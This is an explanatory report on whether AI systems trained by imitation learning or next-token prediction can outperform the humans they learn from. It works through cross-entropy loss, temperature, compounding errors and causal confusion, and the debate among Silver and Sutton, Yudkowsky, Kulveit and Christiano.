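# Can AI Systems Trained to Imitate People Become Better Than People?

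## What it means for a machine to imitate or predict people

Imitation learning builds AI systems from records of what people or programs did, such as chess moves, steering commands, the motions of a robot arm or written text. Researchers usually call whoever produced the records the expert, but "demonstrator" is a better word, since many of the people in such records are not very good at what they are doing. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces the approach to the late 1980s and ALVINN, an early self-driving system that mapped visual input directly to control commands. The largest use of imitation learning today is in language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn mostly by predicting existing text one piece at a time.

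Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that whether a system that learns by copying people can become better than them is a common point of confusion in their field. They answer that designers generally do not intend an imitator to outperform its expert, and that methods with that aim add another mechanism to the copying. Whatever the designers intend, what these methods can produce depends on exactly what the training penalises and how people use the model afterwards.

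### Copying a move, predicting a word

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to output the action that a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. Suppose a recorded chess game begins with both players advancing their king's pawns two squares, and White then moves a knight to f3. This gives one training example, with the position as the input and the knight move as the answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible move, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the knight move more probable in that position, regardless of whether the move was good.

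*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a family of models trained to predict human chess moves using a large set of fast games played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. The models also receive both players' ratings, which measure skill from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans. They can therefore predict what someone of a given strength would play, including blunders. The largest model's top guess matched the human's move in 57.1% of 884,049 test positions.

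Next-token prediction does the same with text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given "She poured the tea into the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the one the writer used, say "cup". The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next situation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning for this reason, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that the two training objectives are the same formula.

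Chess makes the overlap easy to see, because a game is also a piece of text. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, wrote games out in ordinary notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and so on) and trained a small language model to continue them character by character, with no board and no rules. And in the comparison that Monroe and colleagues print, GPT-3.5, a general language model, matched 53.7% of human moves, ahead of the 52.0% of Maia-2, an earlier model built specifically to predict human chess. (GPT-3.5 had the earlier moves of the game to go on and Maia-2 did not, so the contest was a bit uneven.)

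### The loss, and why being right can cost more than being typical

Both kinds of training minimise the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a recorded situation, $a_i$ is what the demonstrator did in it, $q(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability the model gave that action, and $N$ is the number of examples. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023) uses this loss for agents that learn video games from recorded play. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) states it for text.

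If the model gave the knight move a probability of 0.6, the penalty for that example is −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it gave "cup" a probability of 0.15, the penalty is 1.90. The loss is the average of the two penalties, 1.20. The penalty would be 4.61 if the model gave a probability of 0.01 to something that then happened, and infinite if it gave a probability of zero, so a model does badly if it rules out anything that people do.

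Now suppose that ten players reach the same chess position. Six bring out the king's knight, three bring out a bishop and one brings out the other knight. Three different models would incur these average penalties:

| Probabilities for knight / bishop / other knight | Average penalty (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 1.26 |

The model with the lowest loss is the one that copies the proportions in the data. Suppose the king's knight is also the best move. Then the model in the bottom row plays better chess than the ten people, but its loss is higher than that of the model in the middle row, which has learned nothing about the position. This is because cross-entropy measures only how well a model's predictions fit what people did, not how good the moves are.

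The general rule behind the table is a split of the loss into two parts, which Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) set out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*:

$$L(q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of the data, and $H(p)$ is its entropy, which measures how unpredictable the demonstrators are. No change to the model can reduce this entropy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when the two agree. In the chess example, the entropy is 0.90, and the overconfident model's KL divergence adds 0.36.

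How unpredictable a person's next word or move is depends on what the model gets to see. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, point out that the lowest possible loss depends only on the data and falls as the stretch of preceding text grows longer. Earlier positions also help in predicting chess moves, up to a point. Maia-3 predicted human moves substantially better when its input included the seven previous positions, but extending that to thirty-one brought no significant gain. The 57.1% should therefore be compared with the highest accuracy possible, not with 100%. Where people split six to three to one among three moves, even the best possible predictor names the right move only 60% of the time, and nobody knows the highest possible accuracy across all of Lichess.

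The floor for real text is also uncertain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use 0.317 nats per byte for web pages collected in August 2026, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. A byte is about one letter of English, so over a five-letter word and its space, 0.317 nats per byte is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely words. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) estimates about 0.71 bits per byte, or 0.49 nats, for its own texts, based on the lowest loss that any of its models reached. That method can only overestimate the floor, so the two figures do not conflict, but they leave considerable doubt about how much the best models can still improve. The floor is a property of the text and does not depend on how well a person could guess the next word.

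Rohatgi and colleagues show that a low loss limits how far an imitator's performance can fall below its demonstrators'. For any measure of quality that scores outputs from 0 to 1, the imitator's average score falls short of the demonstrators' average by at most the Hellinger distance between their two distributions. This distance shrinks towards zero as the data grow, provided that the model is flexible enough to represent the demonstrators. If it is not, errors can build up with the length of the task, and the imitator can easily end up worse than its demonstrators. For example, a driving system trained to imitate people may steer slightly wrong, reach a position that no human driver recorded, steer worse there, and gradually leave the road. Whether an imitator can outperform its demonstrators requires a separate argument, and the answer depends partly on what happens after training.

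### Temperature

A trained model supplies probabilities, and somebody still has to turn them into a single move or word. The plain way is to draw at random in proportion, so that a move with probability 0.3 comes up three times in ten. Most systems allow an adjustment called temperature, written $T$, which replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of $T = 1$, the model's probabilities stay the same. As $T$ approaches zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, and above 1 the answers become more varied, as Verine and colleagues explain.

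At $T = 1$, the three answers from before keep their probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $T = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so the ratio between the first and second answers grows from 2 to $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The first answer now has a probability of 99.9% and the second about 0.1%, while the third would turn up less than twice in a hundred million draws on average. The effect is weaker when the probabilities start closer together. With 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a temperature of 0.1 gives 79%, 21% and just under 1%.

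Sampling at a low temperature departs from imitation. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in which people choose each move, but at $T = 0.1$ the model no longer reproduces those proportions. Instead, it almost always makes the move that most players would make. If the demonstrators make different mistakes but agree on the good moves, the model could play better than most of them. But if six in ten make the same mistake, the model makes it almost every time.

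A lower temperature often helps for a second reason. In most contexts, grammar and sense rule out nearly all tokens, but these models give every token a probability above zero. Verine and colleagues argue that a model therefore always leaves some probability on unacceptable continuations, and that lowering the temperature reduces it. An improvement at low temperature may thus come from cancelling the model's own errors as well as those of the demonstrators.

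Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities of each token separately, regardless of what is likely to follow. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) contrasts this with sharpening the probabilities of complete answers. In a two-token example, one opening token leads only to uncertain continuations. Token-by-token sampling at $T = 0.5$ leaves 0.308 of the probability on answers that start with that token, while the same sharpening applied to whole answers leaves 0.213. So the description of a low-temperature model as giving the most common answer is exact for a chess move or a multiple-choice question, but only approximate for an essay or a proof.

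### What "human level" can mean

People who say that a system has passed human level may mean very different standards. The lowest is the performance of the average demonstrator, which may differ greatly from that of people in general. Tuyls and colleagues trained agents to play the dungeon game NetHack, using a hand-written program called AutoAscend as the demonstrator. AutoAscend scores about 17,000 points, while human players average about 127,000. An agent that doubled AutoAscend's score would still reach around a quarter of the human average.

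A higher standard is to outperform the best demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model's average score on a test exceeds that of every demonstrator. Because this standard compares averages, a model can meet it without being the best in any one subject. A cryptographer might score 90 on cryptography and 30 on law, and a lawyer the reverse, so that each averages 60 on an exam that covers both. A model that scores 85 in each subject would beat both of them on the exam, but it would still score lower than the cryptographer on cryptography and the lawyer on law. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky with equal competence, which no human can do. A high average across subjects doesn't show whether the chatbot knows more law than a good lawyer.

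Another standard is the best person alive, who may well be missing from the training data. A chess model that learned only from players rated up to 1000 but played at 1500 would far surpass those players, yet it would lose almost every game to a grandmaster.

The hardest standard to meet is the performance of people working together. Abreu and colleagues note that a group can outdo each of its members by voting, by passing each question to whoever knows the subject, or by combining two specialists' knowledge. A model could beat each of a hundred players individually and still lose to the hundred if they voted on each move. The rest of this report states which standard each claim of above-human performance meets.

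### Where imitation sits in the making of a current model

Developers now build language models in several stages, and imitation dominates only the early ones. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of existing text. Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, a much smaller set of example answers of the kind they want. This is still behavioural cloning with the same cross-entropy loss, but the developer now picks the demonstrators. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, followed this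 sequence before chatbots did, first imitating human games and then using reinforcement learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe behavioural cloning as a common way to get a reasonable starting point for other methods.

People disagree about how much the later stages of training change a model. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes one exchange in which the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed to fine-tuning and RLHF as reasons why AI systems are more than next-token predictors, and commenters replied that these are extra layers on a machine that still basically runs on prediction. The essay argues that both sides confuse the task that shaped a system with how the system works inside. It cites an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that the model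 tracks its place in the line using helical curves in a six-dimensional space, unlike a human typist. The essay's distinction seems right as far as it goes. A model can match human output without using the human method, so calling its training "imitation" does not by itself imply a limit on its ability, though an unfamiliar mechanism does not show that the ability is any greater.

A finished chatbot that beats people at something has usually been through all the training stages, and its score alone is not enough to tell which stage made it better. This makes it hard to test whether imitation can surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a model already has its specialised knowledge and capacities after the cross-entropy stage, and by testing chess models that had no other training.

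## The view that an imitator stops at its demonstrators' level

Many people expect a system trained to copy humans to become at best as good as the humans it copied. The simplest reason is that the training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the demonstrators', so once they match, further training doesn't change the model.

Training also pulls a model that surpasses its demonstrators back towards their level. In the earlier chess example, the model that gave the king's knight a probability of 0.9 played better than the ten players, but more training on their games would push the 0.9 down towards 0.6. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a performance "ceiling" set by the quality of the demonstrations, which remains even if the imitation is perfect. The paper adds reinforcement learning to overcome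 it.

### Proposition 1

Zhang and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. Suppose that $k$ demonstrators answer questions, and that demonstrator $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. For each question in the training data, chance picks one demonstrator to answer it, with equal odds for all. The answers in the data then follow the average of the demonstrators' probabilities:

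$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

A learner with unlimited data, free to choose any function at all, gets the lowest loss by reproducing $\bar f$ exactly. Now give every answer a reward, and let $R(f)$ be the average reward that $f$ earns on a test. To compute it, one multiplies each answer's reward by its probability and adds up the results, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

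$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, which completes the proof.

An imitator might learn from two demonstrators who each supply half of its data, one right 70% of the time and the other 50%. If it reproduces their answers in the same proportions, it will be right 60% of the time, which is better than the weaker demonstrator but worse than the stronger one. Adding an equal share of answers from a third demonstrator who is right 90% of the time raises the imitator's accuracy to 70%, still 20 points below the best demonstrator's.

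An imitator trained on specialists does not surpass them either. The cryptographer and the lawyer from the previous section each scored 90 in their own subject and 30 in the other's. Their imitator in effect picks one of them at random to copy, so it scores 60 in both subjects. That equals each specialist's average on the exam, but the imitator excels in neither subject.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question. The result still holds if one demonstrator answers more often than another, as long as their shares are the same for every question. If the better demonstrator supplied nine answers in ten, for example, the imitator would be right 68% of the time, still below that demonstrator's 70%. Relaxing this assumption can break the result only if the shares vary from question to question, for instance because people mostly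 answer what they know about. Zhang and colleagues accept that this might let a model outperform its best demonstrator. They also assume that the model samples its answers directly from its learned probabilities, at a temperature of 1.

The assumption of unlimited data goes with the assumption that every possible question has some chance of appearing in training. This fails in chess, where most positions after about move 15 are new and a model has to generalise from similar ones. Finally, the test questions are fixed in advance. In a real game or on a real road, each action affects which situation comes next, and imitators tend to have trouble with this.

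### Small errors that add up

Errors can compound, with one slip leading to others, as in the previous section's example of a car that gradually left the road. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as follows. Let a task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the total expected cost. If the imitator departs from the demonstrator's choice with an average probability of $\epsilon$ in the situations that the demonstrator met, then

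$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The chance that the imitator leaves the demonstrator's path at some point is at most $T\epsilon$. In the worst case, it leaves at the first step and incurs the full penalty at all $T$ steps. Multiplying that chance by the $T$ steps gives the bound $T^2\epsilon$. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the penalty does grow this way.

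Suppose a self-driving car makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong on the stretches of road that its human demonstrator drove. A 100-second drive has 1,000 decisions. If no error led to another, the car would make 0.1 wrong decisions per drive on average. If every decision after the first error is also wrong, the average is about 48 and the bound is 100. For a ten-second drive, that average is 0.5 and the bound is 1. So if the car never recovers from an error, a drive ten times as long has roughly a hundred times as many wrong decisions.

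Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is to let the imitator drive, ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each situation it got into, and retrain on the enlarged data. The extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now counts errors in the situations the imitator itself reaches, and $u$ is the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the demonstrator took over immediately afterwards. With $u = 5$ and the same error rate, the extra cost of the 1,000-decision drive is at most 0.5. But this requires a demonstrator who is available to answer questions, and nobody can ask the people who wrote old web pages what they would have written next.

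Later work has made the problem look milder for text and games, and worse for robots. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even one that can query the demonstrator. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* then showed that growth is slower under three fairly mild assumptions: the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the model can represent that behaviour, and the model applies the same rule at every step. Behavioural cloning with cross-entropy loss then needs ten times as many demonstrations for a task ten times as long, where the older analysis required a hundred times as many.

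The improvement comes from looking at whole runs. Given enough demonstrations, the chance of straying anywhere in a run becomes small, and straying can lower the total score by at most $T$. If the whole task has a single score on a fixed scale, such as a win or a loss, the bound does not depend on the task's length. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. The shortfall can still grow quadratically when demonstrators vary their choices at random, as people do, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

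These results depend on the model being able to represent its demonstrators, and a model of all the text on the internet may not be able to. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when it can't, under any training objective that sums a penalty over tokens, the worst-case error grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. A method without this flaw exists, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

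Steering angles and motor commands vary continuously, so an imitator can almost never match them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with task length. This can happen even when the machine being controlled settles down by itself after a disturbance, as long as the demonstrator and the imitator both respond smoothly and without randomness.

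The proof uses two hypothetical machines that look identical in the demonstrations, but the right way to control each one would destabilise the other. Any imitator that follows the data closely therefore destabilises one of them. Leaving the controls alone would be safe on both, but it would not be imitation. In the simulation, a controller that did nothing and one that sent random commands both did worse than the trained imitators at first, but better than all of them by the end.

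Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain behavioural cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations, and that it helps if the robot commits to several actions at a time, which engineers call action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) pursues both remedies, on the grounds that no change to the learning procedure alone can remove the exponential growth in error. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), error can compound as $2^T$ over $T$ steps, and chunks of $k$ actions reduce this to about $(k+1)^{T/k}$. Over twenty steps, that is a factor of about a million without chunks and about 3,000 with chunks of four. Surprisingly, the improvement is just as large if the robot still decides at every step but uses a slightly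 out-of-date view of its surroundings.

### Copying the wrong cue

An imitator can also predict its demonstrators accurately for the wrong reasons. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and the braking nearly always go together, so a model that sees the dashboard can get a low loss by learning to brake when the light is on. On the road, a model that learned this never starts braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A model trained without seeing the dashboard would have to watch for pedestrians instead, and would drive better.

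To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to what the imitator could see in several simulated control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Imitators with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the imitator with the extra information had a lower loss on demonstrations it had not seen in training, but it scored worse when it played.

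They also point to an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared a model that saw the car's recent path with one that did not:

| | Perplexity on unseen demonstrations (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

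The model that predicted drivers better had about twice as many collisions, so better prediction does not necessarily mean greater skill. For instance, Maia-3 predicts human chess moves better when it is given the previous positions, but that alone does not show that having them makes it play better.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats reliance on the previous action as a widespread form of the problem. Other misleading cues arise by accident from how people recorded the data. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands next to a bowl while a person teaches a robot to make coffee, so the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. Researchers usually fix this with information that the recorded actions lack. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human was looking. De Haan and colleagues train a model that can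 ignore any chosen part of its input, then find out which parts matter by letting the model act or by asking the demonstrator.

### Human data as a limit

Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, give the best-known recent statement of this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They grant that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but write that in many important areas "this approach in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence".

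They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, AI developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the data that could improve a strong system, and that progress from human data alone is slowing. They also argue that even an endless supply of human data would not contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people currently understand.

Silver and Sutton illustrate this with a machine trained on the human thought of its time. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem by spirits, a thousand years ago by God, and three hundred years ago by Newton's laws. People moved from each explanation to the next by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. They argue that a system that cannot do the same becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. They contrast this with AlphaProof, a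 Google DeepMind program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also use the phrase "impenetrable ceiling" in the essay, but they apply it to human judges, not to imitation. If an expert scores cake recipes by reading them, a system trained on those scores cannot discover a good cake that the expert underrates, but it could if it were trained on reports from people who ate the cakes. So some reinforcement learning has a ceiling too, including training on raters' opinions of a chatbot's answers. Sutton took up the same theme in a conference talk in Edmonton. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes the talk as a case for moving beyond learning solely from human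 data.

### Where the arguments are weakest

Silver and Sutton conflate two kinds of new knowledge. Nobody in 1700 could have worked out quantum mechanics in a library, because the necessary observations did not exist. A new theorem, however, follows from axioms already in print, and AlphaProof needed a way to check its attempts but no new facts about the physical world. Their limit is also much higher than the one in Proposition 1, because an echo chamber of everything people have written could still contain more knowledge than any one person has.

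Compounding errors and causal confusion explain why imitators often do worse than their demonstrators, but they do not imply that imitators can't do better. Ross and Bagnell's bound limits only how much worse an imitator can do, so an imitator that beats its demonstrator also satisfies it. The worst case also assumes that one mistake ruins everything after it. That may be true when a car leaves the road, but a chess player who loses a pawn can still win.

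The proof of Proposition 1 is correct, so we can avoid its conclusion only by dropping an assumption. Unaltered sampling is the easiest to drop, because lowering the temperature requires changing only one setting. Zhang and colleagues show that a model sampled at a lower temperature can outperform all its demonstrators.

The argument from the loss is right that training stops once the model's behaviour matches the data, but it doesn't follow that the model has only the demonstrators' abilities. To give the knight move its correct probability of 60%, a model may have to infer what sort of player finds the move and what sort overlooks it, which the players themselves never had to know.

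## The view that predicting people takes more ability than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known mainly for his warnings about advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what someone will write often takes far more ability than writing it. The expectation that an imitator stops at human level rests partly on the assumption that it takes no more. By "GPTs" he means language models trained to predict the next token. A commenter below the essay described skilled Google engineers who thought such models had to level off at human intelligence because the internet is human-level, but who changed their minds when they heard one of Yudkowsky's examples.

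Yudkowsky's argument leads to machines that outdo people only if three claims are true: the training objective still rewards improvement above human level, training actually produces that improvement, and the improvement shows in what the model writes. The third claim doesn't follow from the first two, because a model could predict people superbly and still write exactly like them. His essay is mostly about the first claim.

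### Easy to write, hard to predict

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list picked two primes and multiplied them. A model that predicts the page from left to right gets the product first and has to factorise it. For 8,633 that takes a few minutes by hand, but nobody knows a practical way to do it for the product of two well-chosen primes of several hundred digits. A model that cannot factorise can do little better than guess each digit of the first prime, for a loss of about 2.3 nats per digit. Once the first prime is on the page, ordinary division gives the second. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to factorise products of large primes. He uses the example only to show that a predictor may need more ability than the writer.

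His next example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters and is extremely hard to run in reverse. Anyone can make a page of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it, but predicting the text from the hash requires reversing the function. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real ones. The first network could choose a text, compute its hash and print the hash first, and the second network would accept the result even if it checked the hash. A predictor can't choose the text, because its loss depends on the pair that somebody else wrote. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment that a GAN would face an even harder task if it had to complete a given piece of text convincingly. The difficulty therefore seems to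 come from having to continue someone else's text rather than from the cross-entropy loss itself.

Few people publish lists of hashes, but ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists run an experiment and then write down the result, while a model has to guess the result from the description of the experiment. A journalist reports what happened yesterday, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Much text also took far longer to write than a model has to predict it. A person might spend an hour writing lines for a rap battle, but a model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky loosely estimates at 200 serial steps. Commenters replied that people can also improvise rap, which is true, but very few people improvise mathematical proofs.

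Predicting people's mistakes can also take more ability than making them. A pupil who writes that 7 × 8 is 54 only had to get it wrong, but a model that gave "54" a high probability must have learned how this pupil goes wrong. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their mistakes, though she need not be prone to them herself. In his most extreme example, a person asked for random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that had read everything this person ever posted might give "mongo" a probability of 20%, for a penalty of 1.6 nats, compared with 10.8 nats for a blind guess among 50,000 tokens. Predicting the word that well would take an absurd amount of intelligence, even though the person needed no particular intelligence to invent it.

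### Text as a record of the world

Much of what people write down comes from sources other than people. Nardo, in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, gives the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A person put the games on the internet, but a model has to play at Stockfish's level to predict the moves well. Nardo suggests thinking of the internet as written by the entire universe, with people as the parts that touch the keyboard.

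An imitator that could do no better than its demonstrators could still surpass people if the demonstrators were not human. The demonstrator in a Stockfish game is Stockfish, so an imitator that equalled it would beat every human player. In a table of share prices, the demonstrator is in effect the market.

If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies the same idea to science. Its page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* imagines a model trained only on texts from before 1601 that has to predict the journal of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night but never worked out the laws that planets follow. Training would strengthen whatever helped the model predict the next position, including when Mars would seem to move backwards across the sky. According to the site, training the model to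 keep improving at this would strongly favor developing scientific insights that Brahe never had.

*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a more everyday version. A doctor writes that a patient became confused and began to tremble, then gives the level of ammonia in the patient's blood. The doctor only has to copy the measurement, but a model trained to predict the text has to infer it from the symptoms. If the model predicts "elevated" and the next word is "normal", training slightly weakens whatever in the model led to the wrong guess.

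*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, published in the newsletter AGI Friday in 2026, repeats this argument using the example of a new disease. Bat farmers come in with a cough and later develop a fever, and doctors record the cases without understanding the illness. A model that predicted these case histories more and more accurately would eventually have to contain a theory of the disease. The article concludes that there is "no clear ceiling" on how capable such a model could get, though it doesn't claim that current models are smarter than people.

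These examples weaken Silver and Sutton's objection that human data cannot contain discoveries beyond what people currently understand. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses from observations in Brahe's journals, even though the journals did not contain the laws of planetary motion. However, the argument covers only discoveries that can be worked out from existing records.

The incentive to make such discoveries may also be tiny. Training averages the loss over all tokens, so a token recording the position of Mars counts no more than the word "the". If one token in a million recorded such a position, and perfect astronomy lowered the loss on each by five nats, the average loss would fall by 0.000005 nats. Ward A, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, gives the example of a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People testing the model care about the name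 of the country, but "rainy" and "capital" count just as much in the loss.

Training works by small steps, so it also matters whether small improvements in a method improve its predictions. A slightly better theory of Mars immediately makes slightly better predictions. With a hash function, a nearly correct method predicts no better than no method, so training can't improve the predictions gradually. The hash example proves that a perfect score is beyond human ability, but Brahe's journal is a much better example of how training could make a model more capable than the people it learns from.

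### Whether the task is harder than being human

Yudkowsky goes further and calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the GPTs' training task is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a comment on 9 April 2023. He agrees that the task isn't capped at human level, but argues that human brains also work partly by predicting their sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. Doing it perfectly, he argues, would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. He gives the example of a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper that announced the Higgs boson, which meant predicting the combined results of an enormous number of particle collisions.

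Kulveit thinks people and GPTs differ in the data they predict, how they are built and the resources they have. He argues that the difficulty of a task is weak evidence of the ability of whoever attempts it. As an example, he offers his reader a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. The offer gives the reader an extremely hard task and a large reward, but doesn't make the reader any smarter.

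*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* calls minimising prediction error the brain's core function. Astral Codex Ten uses the same theory to defend language models against the charge that they are "just" predictors. It suggests that a child learns to add partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". The theory is influential in neuroscience, though not settled. If it is right, people are themselves predictors with an unlimited task and limited abilities.

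Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that being a human is not enough to solve the GPTs' task. He was answering people who thought that a machine trained on human text could have no use for abilities that humans lack. Kulveit agreed that those people are wrong, but still thought that parts of the essay's reasoning were invalid. A later reviewer, commenting below *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, complained that the title describes what GPTs are, while the essay argues only about their training task. Another commenter read the examples as showing that the prediction objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Kulveit's criticism does not refute this narrower claim, which is enough to disprove the view that training on human text by itself limits a model to human ability.

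### What training has achieved

Christiano thinks GPTs are far from the best possible score on their task, so the difficulty of doing it perfectly is little evidence of their ability. He compares their situation to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in strongly encrypted form. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, which in a sense is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a player with no special ability can ignore the encrypted message, pick at random, and still win a third of the time.

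A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected more bluntly that the essay gives no reason to think real architectures, with a realistic size and amount of data, can ever predict that well. Someone replied that Yudkowsky had not claimed they would and was only rebutting the argument that they couldn't.

*If Anyone Builds It* concedes the same gap. Its text, drafted in early 2025, says that language models were not yet quite exceeding their teachers, and a note cites studies in which models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Those studies are uncomfortably close to the Brahe example. The models may have failed partly because good predictions don't require the right theory. For centuries before Newton, astronomers predicted the planets fairly well with circles moving on circles. A later note on the page adds that AI systems have since begun to do new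 mathematics and to outperform human mathematicians in some ways. AlphaGo, the site's other favourite example, learned from games against itself as well as from human games, so its victories cannot show what imitation alone achieves.

A more direct test is to compare how well people and models predict text. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) did this with two online games. In the first, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at random passages from a collection of web pages, one token at a time, and saw the right answer after each guess. The participants were staff and advisers of the researchers' lab or members of a Facebook group, and they were paid $30 an hour.

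People guessed the right token 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

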